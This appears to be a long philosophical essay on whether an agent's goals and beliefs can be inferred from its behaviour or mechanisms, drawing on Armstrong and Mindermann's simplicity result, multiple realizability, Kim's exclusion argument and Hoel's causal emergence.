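Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. They prove that, in a reasonable programming language, pairs like the three in the table are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. "Reasonable" means that the few basic operations used in the proof take only short programs. The proof works like this:

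1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three pairs with a few extra instructions. For the habit, the planner just follows the policy. For the rational planner, whatever the agent does gets a value of 1 and everything else gets 0. For the anti-rational planner, both the values and the way of choosing are reversed.

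They also prove that reversing any pair produces another that is about equally simple. So simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the correct account of what a person wants over an account in which they want the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account of a human being that people would find sensible is more complex than the three pairs, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is the amount of detail in human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get the size of each such effect right.

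The proven part limits what the compression criterion can show. If any of the three pairs gives a short description of the agent's behaviour, all three do. So compression can show a pattern in what the agent does without showing what it wants, or that it wants anything. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

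Still, explaining behaviour by a "habit" does less to rule out goals than the word suggests. A chess program can face far too many positions for anyone to list its move in each, so a short description of its habit would probably have to include some way of comparing moves. That comparison is much of the reason we are tempted to say the program has goals. The theorem shows only that we can't use simplicity to decide which part of the description to call a value or whether to reverse its sign, so the comparison may still be real.

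### Looking inside

An obvious reply is that we should look at how the agent works. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice should call if she wants his money and thinks she will win, or if she wants to flatter him and thinks she will lose. She calls, perhaps because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob and has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

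If Alice were a program, we could read her code to try to work out what she wants. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. These are different processes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can infer what she wants from them only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

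The same difficulty affects the agent that picks A. If an engineer finds the rule "pick A", with no values to compare, she has good evidence of a habit. But suppose she finds that the agent stores −1 for A and 0 for B, and picks the option with the lower number. She would probably say that the numbers are costs and that the agent is sensibly avoiding the higher one. To decide whether a number is a value or a cost, she has to consider what it makes the agent do, so she is relying on behaviour again.

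Reading the chess program's code won't settle the argument between the designer and the spectator either. Both can accept that the scoring routine gives attacks high scores, but they disagree about whether a score estimates how much a move helps to win or measures how much the program wants to make it. If the program lowered its scores for attacks after losing games, that would be good reason to side with the designer. A program that never learns provides no such evidence, though the designer could still appeal to the programmer's purpose.

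### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation or from a preference for simplicity.

Economists make such an assumption openly when they infer what people want by supposing that they choose what they most value. People in the same situation often choose differently, though. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists deal with this by adding momentary preferences that the chooser is aware of and the economist isn't. On the usual version of this model, the probability of choosing A over B is

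P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ))

where d is how much more A is worth, momentary preferences aside, and σ is how widely those preferences vary. If d equals σ, the person picks A about 73 per cent of the time.

Rawat and Rust show that a machine-learning model in which the agent values varied choices gives exactly the same probabilities. Other researchers use the same formula for agents who make random mistakes. So someone who picks B may have wanted it most at that moment, been varying her choices, or made a mistake. Observers have to assume something about her rationality before they can say which of her choices are noise.

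The philosopher David Lewis offered a way to treat such assumptions as more than the observer's preferences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought an interpretation of someone must satisfy six constraints. For example, it should mostly credit the person with the beliefs and desires they ought to have, and these should give them reasons for what they do. If two radically different interpretations satisfied all six perfectly, Lewis would have concluded that some constraint was missing.

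If constraints like these are part of what it is to believe and want things, the anti-rational agent is no longer a serious possibility, because a state that always leads an agent away from B isn't a desire for B. This argument is convincing, and interpretationists can make it too. Lewis was also confident that a further constraint would always turn up, but that is harder to accept because people don't fully agree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. *Measuring the Mental*, an article that defends the comparison with measurement, concludes that indeterminacy about meaning rests largely on indeterminacy about rationality. If so, norms of rationality could rule out an interpretation on which Ella always acts against her own desires,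 but still not decide between Brown and Jones.

### What the good interpretations have in common

Another reply is that only the features shared by all the good interpretations are real. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson's remark that, once Quine has persuaded us to give up the myth of meanings, we can ask "what is invariant". This works well for temperature, as the comparison of the two rises shows.

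For the agent that picks A, the reply works only if we first use norms of rationality, and sometimes facts about the agent's internal workings, to decide which interpretations are good. If we allow every pair of planner and reward function that fits, the interpretations agree only that the agent picks A, which is just its behaviour. If we exclude self-defeating planners, and find that the agent compares values instead of following a fixed rule, the remaining interpretations also agree that it prefers A.

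Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that, given such restrictions, we can calculate what the interpretations share. They imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, X and Y, and picks the one it expects to do best. It has learned exactly what each does under normal conditions, where X works for 60 per cent of patients and Y for 40 per cent. Suppose it now has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Bellot and colleagues give two sets of beliefs that fit everything the system has learned. In the first, X would work for 80 per cent of these patients and Y for 20 per cent. In the second, X would work for 40 per cent and Y for 80 per cent.

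Observers therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose. But they can prove that it expects X to do at most 80 percentage points better than Y, and at most 40 points worse. In other cases, the limits are narrow enough to rule out a treatment. Quine's problem was different, because here someone could give the system such a patient and see what it does. The observers' lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no fact about what the system expects.

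Brown and Jones may have no such test. If so, we can say that Ella has the beliefs and desires they agree about, and that there may be no fact about whether she intended to kill herself a month before she did. That sounds strange if an intention must be either present or absent. In *Patterns, noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) argues that no sentence fully captures what someone believes, so different sentences can describe the same belief, although some mislead. A month before her death, Ella may have been in a state that neither "she intends to" nor "she doesn't intend to" describes well.

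The designer and the spectator agree that the chess program compares moves, that it rates attacks higher than a player who wanted to win should, and that it plays the move it rates highest. The designer also treats the high rating as a mistaken belief, though it could equally be an unusual desire.

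## Grain of description and reduction

The designer and the spectator both describe the chess program as comparing moves, overrating attacks and playing whatever it rates highest. That description leaves out almost everything else about the program, so many differently written programs could fit it. Similarly, saying that two people both think it will rain ignores nearly all the differences between their brains. Some philosophers conclude that a belief can't be any particular kind of mechanism. Others reply that we haven't yet described the mechanisms at the right level of detail.

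### A lamp with two switches

The grain of a description is how finely it distinguishes the states of a system. A coarse-graining maps each fine-grained state to exactly one coarser state, and several fine-grained states can map to the same coarser one.

Take a staircase lamp with a switch at the bottom and another at the top, wired so that it is on when the switches match:

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Lamp |
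|---|---|---|
| up | up | on |
| up | down | off |
| down | up | off |
| down | down | on |

The mapping from switch positions to "on" and "off" turns four states into two. Someone who knows only that the lamp is on can predict that moving either switch will turn it off. A different mapping groups the first three rows together as "at least one switch up". If she knows only that the system is in this group, she can't predict whether it will still be there after someone moves the bottom switch. It will stay if both switches were up, but leave if only the bottom one was.

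We can state the difference exactly. Let f(x) be the coarse state that x belongs to, and T(x) the fine state that follows x when someone moves a given switch. The coarse description predicts its own future if, for all fine states x and y,

if f(x) = f(y), then f(T(x)) = f(T(y)).

"On" and "off" meet this condition for both switches. A single group containing all four states also meets it but yields no interesting predictions, so the condition isn't enough to make a grouping useful.

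Two groupings can also overlap without either being a finer version of the other. "Bottom switch up" covers the first two rows, and "lamp on" covers the first and last, so the two groupings can't be placed on a single scale from fine to coarse.

### What "reduction" can mean

People who ask whether belief reduces to mechanism may be asking about any of these:

- **Translation:** every statement about beliefs means the same as some statement in mechanistic vocabulary.
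- **Derivation:** the laws of psychology follow from the laws of a more basic science, together with bridge principles that connect the terms of the two.
- **Identity of instances:** each particular case of believing something is a particular physical state or event, even if these have no physical description in common.

Translation fails even for temperature. People understood the word long before they knew about the motions of atoms, and nobody counts this against temperature.

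Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences*, gives a simple example of derivation. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. They can then derive the cooks' law from what they know about how these substances react. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives the general form. If a law says that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations, reducing it requires three further laws:

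S₁ ↔ P₁  S₂ ↔ P₂  P₁ → P₂

The first two are bridge laws, which link the kinds in the higher-level law to physical kinds. The third is a law of physics.

Fodor's "token physicalism" is the view that every event the sciences describe is a physical event. He argues that someone can accept it without expecting to derive the special sciences (those other than basic physics) from physics. The special sciences could be about nothing but physical events and still sort those events in a way that physicists never would. He expected to find sentence-like symbols in every believer, but he didn't expect the symbols to be made of the same kind of physical stuff in each one.

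### Pegs and money

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against reduction with the example of a wooden peg. Sober (1999) describes it in detail in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. The peg is a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side, and it goes through a square hole one inch across but not through a round hole of the same width. Putnam attributes this to the shape and size of the peg and the holes, and to the rigidity of the peg and the board. When someone pushes the peg in straight, it fits the square hole because its side is less than an inch, and sticks at the round one because its diagonal, √2 times its side, is about 1.33 inches. One could deduce the same result from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board. But that calculation wouldn't show that any rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 and 1 inch would do the same, whether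 it was made of oak or steel.

Fodor uses money to make a similar argument about laws. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. For example, if people must accept worn silver coins at the same value as full-weight ones, they will spend the worn coins and hoard the others. Fodor supposes that the law is true and that every exchange of money is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list joined by "or". He says that if this list named a kind that physicists use in their laws, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

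A higher-level kind is multiply realized when it occurs in systems with relevantly different mechanisms. Putnam thought mental states were multiply realized in the way computer programs are, since the same program can run on machines that are built very differently. An octopus could be hungry although its brain is unlike a person's, and so perhaps could a machine with no neurons. If the same is true of the belief that it will rain, no single kind of mechanism can take the place of P₁ in a bridge law.

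A defender of the argument from omission can use this to improve premise 1, by saying that even an account that covers every instance of the belief may contain no mechanistic kind that matches it. Fodor accepts something like this but draws the opposite conclusion about what is real. He thinks that there are special sciences because of "the way the world is put together", and that there would still be special sciences if neurons were large and easy to see.

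His view also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. A woman who wants to stay dry and thinks it is raining will usually take her umbrella, but she won't if she faints in the hall. A physiologist can explain the faint without finding an exception to any law of physics. Similarly, a loose wire would create an exception to the rule about the staircase lamp without violating any law of electricity.

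### How much of the detail matters

Sober doubts that the peg example supports Putnam's conclusion. A description of the particles may be tedious, but he says that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". The peg's green colour is irrelevant because it plays no part in causing the result, whereas the particles do. He thinks the choice between a short explanation that covers many cases and a detailed one that covers few is a matter of taste.

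One of his examples suggests a less subjective answer. Suppose cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients, A₁ or A₂, and that these give smokers lung cancer with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then

p = p₁ × Pr(A₁ | smoker) + p₂ × Pr(A₂ | smoker).

If p₁ is 20 per cent, p₂ is 5 per cent, and half of smokers inhale A₁ and half inhale A₂, p is 12.5 per cent. If manufacturers change their recipes so that four-fifths of smokers inhale A₂, p falls to 8 per cent, although neither ingredient has become safer. Someone who knows only that a person smokes is relying on p, which changes with the share of smokers who inhale each ingredient unless p₁ and p₂ are equal.

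The peg is like the case in which they are equal. All the arrangements of particles that make up a rigid cube of that size give the same result, so adding the arrangement to the explanation doesn't improve the prediction. Sober is right that the particles explain why the peg goes through. But whether a certain detail makes a difference to a certain effect isn't a matter of taste, even if some people enjoy details more than others. (Some philosophers also think that a cause should be in proportion to its effect, which is a further claim.)

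Sober also questions Fodor's objection to long lists joined by "or". Fodor accepts that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates and that friction causes heat, but he denies that "sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat" is a law. Sober replies that the law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure also covers a list of cases, such as 101°C and 102°C. He admits that these cases all involve the same physical process, but he doesn't see why the cases covered by a law must do so. He thinks that if someone could list every mechanism for a belief and show that each leads to the right behaviour, this would explain why the psychological law holds.

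That seems right for a complete list. For belief, the list would have to include every mechanism that could ever function as a belief, including those in animals and machines nobody has yet imagined, and we would still want to know why they all belonged on it.

Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, complains that Putnam asks more of reduction in psychology and economics than physicists ask of it in their own field. Putnam had objected that nobody could deduce a capitalist economy from the structure of people's brains. Lugg answers that nobody can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws alone either. To derive them, even approximately, one must add that the central body is much heavier than the others and that all the bodies are far apart. This helps reductionists with Cummins's example of two identical copies of the chess program, where only the copy that meets strong players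 brings its queen out early. They can include the opponents in the description, just as a physicist includes the container when calculating the pressure of a gas.

### Matching the grain

Belief may not be multiply realized. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (a 1997 conference paper, expanded in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale think it seems to be only because philosophers have compared coarse descriptions of minds with fine descriptions of brains. An octopus and a human may both count as hungry because both look for food, but they look for different foods in different ways, so a more detailed psychology would put them in different states. Bechtel and Mundale say that if we ignore such psychological differences, we should also ignore comparable differences between brains, and that our classifications of psychological states and brain states will then usually match. The belief that it is about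 to rain can also be described coarsely or finely, depending on whether we associate it with avoiding wetness in general or with looking for an umbrella.

Bechtel and Mundale support this with the practice of neuroscientists. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He studied 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. In the early 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used monkeys with brain damage to distinguish a visual pathway that identifies objects from one that locates them, and others applied the distinction to people. Brain-imaging researchers average their results over many people. Bechtel and Mundale point out that averaging would reveal much less if the same ability depended on different areas in different people.

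This is good evidence that mammals' brains divide up the work of seeing in similar ways, but it tells us less about particular beliefs. A scientist could find the areas that everyone uses to remember facts without finding anything common to all those who believe it will rain. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to the 1999 paper, argues that the evidence is a poor test because species that inherited a structure from a common ancestor will tend to use it in similar ways. A better test is whether brains that evolved a trait separately produce it by different means, which would support multiple realization, or by the same means, which would count against it.

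It is also unclear what it takes for two grains to match. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* notes that vision, colour vision and normal three-colour vision form a series from coarse to fine, but asks what the corresponding series would be for brains. As the staircase lamp shows, two ways of grouping states may not be finer or coarser versions of each other. Fodor makes this claim about psychology and physics, which he says "cross-classify" things. If he is right, adding or removing detail will not make their groupings match. One could always sort brain states by the psychological states they go with, but that would guarantee the match, so finding it would not be a discovery.

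### When is a difference in mechanism relevant?

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) think philosophers often mistake a short description for a multiply realized kind. Physicists describe a ball rolling down a slope without mentioning what it is made of, and nobody concludes that acceleration is multiply realized. Leaving out a detail doesn't show that the thing described could work in several different ways. They also criticise the step from "the mind computes" to "the mind is multiply realized". If computation is by definition something many materials can do, as Piccinini suggests, then saying that minds compute already assumes that they are multiply realized.

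In a 2016 book, they proposed a test. Two things are multiple realizations of a kind only if they meet these conditions:

1. One science or way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
2. Another science puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make them different in the second science are among those that make them the same in the first.
4. The difference isn't just one that the first science already recognises among members of its kind.

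Corkscrews, an example from Shapiro's earlier work, make this clearer. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail the third condition, because both are rigid enough to pull a cork and the difference in metal plays no part in how they do it. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings that the user presses down are a better candidate, because they remove corks by different means. A slightly longer lever that only makes the cork easier to pull would fail the fourth condition, because anyone comparing corkscrews already knows that some are easier to use than others.

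We can apply the test to Network A and a semantic network, which has a separate node for each proposition. If both answer correctly that dogs have fur, they seem to pass, because they do so by different means. But Bechtel and Mundale could ask what happens when each is damaged. The semantic network could lose one fact at a time and Network A probably couldn't, so a psychologist who studied patterns of forgetting would distinguish the two. Whether they count as alike therefore depends on whether the psychology covers how a system fails as well as what it gets right.

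Both comparisons are legitimate, so a person who wants to know only whether someone will answer a question about dogs can still group the two systems together. But Figdor notes that philosophers still rely heavily on intuition and analogy when they argue that mental states are multiply realized in existing creatures, so it is risky to treat multiple realization as an established fact about belief.

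### Is belief like jade?

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realization, if it is as extensive as Fodor says, is a problem for psychology. His example was jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. Suppose a geologist examines many pieces of jade, finds them all green, and concludes that all jade is green. If every piece happened to be jadeite, she has learned nothing about nephrite. "Jade" is therefore a poor term for stating laws, because finding something true of some samples gives us no reason to expect it of the rest.

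Kim thought that if a mental state has completely different physical realizations, and what it causes depends on its physical make-up, then a discovery about human belief wouldn't support any conclusion about belief in octopuses or Martians. Antireductionists would have to accept either that the mechanisms have enough in common to support laws, in which case belief may reduce to that common feature, or that there is no general science of belief. Kim preferred to divide psychology by species or structure, with human belief reducing to something in human brains and Martian belief to something else.

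Fodor replied that it is an empirical question whether a kind is like jade. He thought people had found many reliable generalisations that hold across very different mechanisms, such as those about money. He admitted he couldn't explain why the world is like this. Loewer (2009) reports that Fodor was left asking the question in the paper's title, *Why is there anything except physics?*

Selection can explain why members of some kinds are alike despite their different mechanisms. Clocks are alike because people keep the ones that tell the time and throw away the others, whatever is inside them. Natural selection and learning may similarly preserve very different mechanisms that let an animal use what it has found out to get what it needs. We should then expect believers to be alike in the ways needed to use information like this, but not necessarily in others. Even jade supports a few generalisations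 of this kind. Both of its minerals are unusually tough, which is one reason people carved both and gave them one name.

The chess program's supposed opinion about its queen looks more like jade. Cummins's versions of the program bring the queen out early for quite different reasons. One of them generates an instruction to deploy the queen, and a player might notice that it also clears its pawns out of the way. He would be unwise to expect this of the other versions, since nothing in them aims at getting the queen out. The programs may have nothing relevant in common except the early queen moves that led people to describe them in the same way.

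### Identity without laws

Davidson thought that each mental event is a physical event even though no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He called this view anomalous monism, "anomalous" meaning that the events aren't subject to laws when we describe them in mental terms. His argument, from a 1970 paper, has three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
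2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law applies to events described in mental terms.

Suppose a woman notices it is raining and this causes her to reach for her umbrella. By the second premise, a strict law covers the two events. By the third, that law doesn't describe the first event as noticing anything. The event must therefore also have the kind of description that strict laws use, which Davidson took to be physical. So the noticing is a physical event, although no general rule connects noticing rain with a kind of brain event.

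Davidson defends the third premise by arguing that we ascribe beliefs by making sense of a person as a whole. If the woman says it is raining but then hangs out her washing, we may decide that she was joking, or that she wants the washing to get wet. Physicists don't have to interpret particles as reasonable in order to describe them. Davidson thinks no strict law can connect mental and physical concepts because we apply them by such different standards.

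Many people would agree that there are no strict laws about belief but doubt that rationality is the reason. Geology and economics have no strict laws either, and Fodor can explain this by the variety of mechanisms. The second premise is also controversial, because people seem to know many causes without knowing of any strict law.

Network A raises a further difficulty if we extend the view from events to lasting beliefs. If the network's belief that dogs have fur is identical with the state of all its connections and biases, then so is its belief that cats have fur. The two beliefs would then be identical with each other, which can't be right. It would be better to say that one physical state gives the network both beliefs, just as one arrangement of atoms gives a flask of helium both its temperature and its pressure. A belief can then depend entirely on physical facts without being identical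 with a physical state of its own.

### Who chooses the grain?

Bechtel and Mundale say that the right grain depends on why someone is making a comparison. This doesn't make beliefs depend on observers, because a person's purpose settles which question they ask but not its answer. Someone who wants to know whether the stairs are lit will group the four combinations of switch positions into "on" and "off", while an electrician tracing a fault will want all four. Neither person can make "at least one switch up" a reliable guide to what moving the bottom switch will do. Dennett makes a similar point about the intentional stance, that people choose whether to classify one another by belief but their choice doesn't determine whether the classification works.

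A sceptic may object that nobody can list the brain states that belong to the belief that it will rain, as one can list the positions in which the lamp is on. If those states shared only the description people give them, the group would be our invention. We can test this by asking what else we learn from knowing that a state belongs to the group. We might ascribe the belief to a woman because of what she said on the telephone, and then predict that she will take in the washing, refuse to water the garden and lend her neighbour an umbrella. If such predictions succeed for people whose brains differ, their states have something in common besides our description of them.

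A successful reduction wouldn't show that beliefs are unreal, just as identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃ didn't show that baking soda is unreal. Sober thinks that people who conclude otherwise misuse a good rule, which is to accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The rule is for choosing between competing hypotheses, and "smoking caused his cancer" doesn't compete with "an ingredient of the smoke caused his cancer". Someone with good evidence for both has no reason to give up the first merely because the second explains the same fact in more detail. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from omission, because a claim can be true and well supported even if a complete physics could explain everything without it.

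A reduction could still count against the reality of beliefs if it corrected too much of what people say about them. Lugg mentions the view that a more basic theory need only correct the higher-level one and explain why it works as well as it does. If neuroscientists made only minor corrections to what people say about belief, they would be telling us what beliefs are like, but if hardly anything survived, belief would be closer to phlogiston, which chemists concluded does not exist.

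Failing to derive beliefs and goals from a mechanistic account doesn't settle whether they are real either, since money exists and matches no physical kind. If neuroscientists never find a single mechanism for the belief that it will rain, we would still have to ask whether the various mechanisms they do find make people act, infer and change their minds as believers should.

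## Whether beliefs cause anything that their parts do not

When a woman ducks because she believes that a brick is flying at her head, a chain of events in her nerves moves her muscles. If that chain is enough to make her duck, it isn't obvious what her belief contributes. Someone could accept that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour and still think that they cause nothing. That view would support premise 2 of the argument from omission, that a mechanistic account explains everything a system does.

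### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim, who compared multiply realized kinds to jade, argued that these four claims can't all be true:

1. **Distinctness:** mental properties, such as believing that a brick is coming, are distinct from physical properties.
2. **Efficacy:** mental properties have physical effects, such as ducking.
3. **Closure:** every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
4. **No systematic overdetermination:** physical effects don't regularly have two sufficient causes.

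By closure, some state of the woman's brain was enough to make her duck. By efficacy, her belief also made her duck, and by distinctness, the belief isn't that brain state. Her ducking therefore had two causes, each sufficient on its own, like the breaking of a window hit by two stones at the same moment. Some events do have two such causes, but it would be very strange if this happened whenever anyone acted on a belief.

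Philosophers avoid the contradiction in different ways:

- Reductionists such as Kim give up distinctness.
- Epiphenomenalists give up efficacy. They think that people have beliefs, but that beliefs have no physical effects. (Eliminativists give it up too, because they think there are no beliefs to have any.)
- Dualists who think that the mind acts on the body from outside physics give up closure.
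- Nonreductive physicalists keep the first three claims. They say that a belief and a brain state can both be sufficient causes without any objectionable overdetermination.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes nonreductive physicalism, Kim's main target, as the dominant view. Davidson can say that when a woman notices a brick and ducks, her noticing is a physical event, so her ducking has only one cause. But Kim can still ask whether that event made her duck because it was a noticing or only because of its physical properties.

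The nonreductive physicalist's best reply is that the woman's case differs from that of the stones. Either person could have thrown a stone without the other, but nobody could have been in exactly the woman's physical state, in her surroundings, without having her belief. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* states the principle behind the argument as a ban on more than one "complete, independent cause" of an effect, and a belief isn't independent of the brain in that way. A companion piece, *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, objects that Kim repeatedly appeals to overdetermination without saying precisely what it is.

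This removes the strange coincidence, but it doesn't yet show that the belief contributes anything, because something could accompany every cause of ducking without helping to cause it.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a way to decide which of two related properties is the cause. As *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example, a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that it is true that she pecked because the target was red and false that she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one.

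On this view, a cause should be proportional to its effect. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" is too general, because Sophie would have ignored a green target.

Yablo thinks a belief is related to a brain state as red is to scarlet. Being scarlet is one way of being red, and being in a certain neural state is one way of believing that a brick is coming. Nobody thinks a target's scarlet colour prevents its redness from causing anything. If one of the woman's neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would still have had the belief and ducked. A description of every neuron is therefore too specific to explain the ducking, and "she was awake" is too general. Her belief that a brick was coming is about specific enough, although "she believed that something hard was about to hit her" may be better, since she would also have ducked a flying shoe.

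The claim about red can be more informative without the claim about scarlet being false, since the scarlet colour was enough to make Sophie peck. Sober's distinction between explaining too much and not explaining at all applies here.

The comparison with colours is also doubtful. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the relation between mind and brain fails three conditions that the relation between red and scarlet meets. One is that a specific property can't be a version of several general ones. (This must still allow scarlet to be a version of both red and coloured, since red is itself a version of coloured.) Network A seems to fail this condition, because a single set of connection strengths gives it both its belief about dogs and its belief about cats. If the objection is right, Yablo needs another explanation of why beliefs and brain states don't compete as causes. He could still use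 proportionality to choose between causes, since that doesn't depend on the comparison with colours.

### Changing a belief and letting the brain vary

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if someone could change Y by intervening on X without affecting Y by any other route. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms. But changing the woman's belief can change what she does. If a friend convinces her that the brick is a foam prop, she stays where she is, although the same light reaches her eyes.

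Her brain has changed as well. Experimenters usually hold other possible causes fixed while they change one, but they can't hold her brain fixed while they change her belief, because a change in the belief requires a change in what realizes it. If Woodward's test required them to, every belief would fail it, and so would temperature, since nobody can warm a flask of helium while leaving all its atoms moving as before. Woodward therefore lets the realization vary and asks whether changing the belief, in whatever way her brain makes the change, would change what she does.

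Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, raises the fat-handedness objection. Someone who intervenes on a higher-level state always intervenes on its physical basis too, as a thick finger may press two piano keys at once. It is then hard to tell whether the state or its physical basis produced the effect.

Woodward's defenders can answer that a belief and its realization aren't separate things, as two keys are. The test also rules out many things that accompany a cause without contributing to its effect. A car's shadow always arrives with the car, but someone can move the shadow by moving a lamp, without affecting the car's arrival. Nobody can change a belief while leaving its realization alone, so the test can't refute someone who is already convinced that the realization does all the causing, though such a person should say the same about the temperature of the helium.

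### When the higher-level cause excludes the lower one

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, examine the principle that a property can't cause something if the physical property it depends on is already sufficient for it. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if G would be present if F were present, and absent if F were absent. Both conditions concern situations close to the actual one.

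They show that on this account the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others, depending on the facts, and they work out the conditions under which it holds. Pigeons can illustrate how this is possible. In each of these cases the target is scarlet and the pigeon pecks:

| The pigeon pecks at | Otherwise the target might have been | Does red make a difference? | Does scarlet make a difference? |
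|---|---|---|---|
| Anything red | Crimson or green | Yes | No |
| Anything red | Green only | Yes | Yes |
| Only scarlet | Crimson or green | No | Yes |

In the top row, "scarlet" fails because the pigeon might have pecked even if the target hadn't been scarlet. In the middle row, both properties make a difference and neither excludes the other. In the bottom row, "red" fails because the pigeon would not have pecked at a nearby red target, the crimson one.

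The woman who ducks resembles the pigeon in the top row. If she hadn't been in that exact neural state, she would probably have been in a slightly different one, held the same belief and ducked anyway. Her belief therefore made a difference to whether she ducked, while her exact neural state was sufficient for ducking but made no difference to it. This reverses Kim's argument, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. List and Menzies conclude that one important instance of the exclusion principle supports the causal autonomy of some higher-level properties.

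List and Menzies's result depends on comparing the belief with a very detailed neural state. A neuroscientist could describe the woman's brain more coarsely, for example by saying that the cells that signal approaching objects were active. If that coarser state also made a difference, the belief wouldn't exclude it as a cause. Bechtel and Mundale would expect neuroscientists to find such descriptions, so the result counts against reducing a belief to a list of neurons but not against reducing it to something less detailed.

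The result also depends on what causation is. Kim can say that a cause produces its effect, and the exact neural state surely produced the movement of the woman's muscles, whatever would have happened without it. Someone who thinks of causes as difference-makers can reply that this gives the neural state all the causal responsibility before asking what the ducking depended on. People ordinarily use both ideas when they talk about causes, and it may be a mistake to expect either one to cover every case. Philosophers who take the difference-making approach also disagree with each other. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger (2021) finds two problems with List and Menzies's account and develops a version closer to Yablo's, which still allows the properties that the special sciences study to be causes.

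### The "Free Lunch" sign

Dennett thinks that to find a pattern that predicts behaviour, as belief does, is already to find a causal power. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York come to believe that there is a free lunch. Changing the sign's colour or typeface affects the crowd less than changing the meaning that passers-by can see in it.

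Woodward's test gives the same result. A restaurant owner could repaint every letter of her "Free Lunch" sign, or reword it as "Lunch is free today", and keep her customers. If she added one letter to make it "Free Launch", she would lose most of them. The effect on the crowd depends on how each change affects the sign's meaning, not on how much paint it takes.

A sceptic can rightly say that the shapes on the sign and the brains of the passers-by are physically sufficient for what happens in either city, and Dennett doesn't deny it. He objects to the assumption that a regularity is causal only if strict laws like those of physics cover it. Still, the meaning has effects only through readers. The offer of a free lunch would have no effect if nobody in the street understood the language on the sign, which is why Dennett refers to *perceivable* meaning.

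### Eight states or two

According to all these replies, a coarse description can identify a cause that a detailed one misses. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues tried to measure this. Hoel illustrates the theory in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) with an eight-state system. From any of the first seven states, the system moves at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. If it is in the eighth, it always stays there.

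Hoel imagines an experimenter who sets the system to each state equally often and watches what it does next. Effective information is the number of bits that the state she set carries about the state that follows:

EI = (uncertainty about the next state overall) − (average uncertainty once we know which state she set)

*A primer on causal emergence* uses interventions because correlations can mislead. Its example is that sales of swimwear in June may predict sales of air conditioners in July without affecting them.

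If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so the overall uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Seven times out of eight she sets a state with seven equally likely successors, which leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty. The eighth state leaves none. So

EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven states into one, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself. When the experimenter sets these two equally often, the overall uncertainty is 1 bit and none remains once we know which state she set, so EI is 1 bit. The description with fewer states has the higher EI, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

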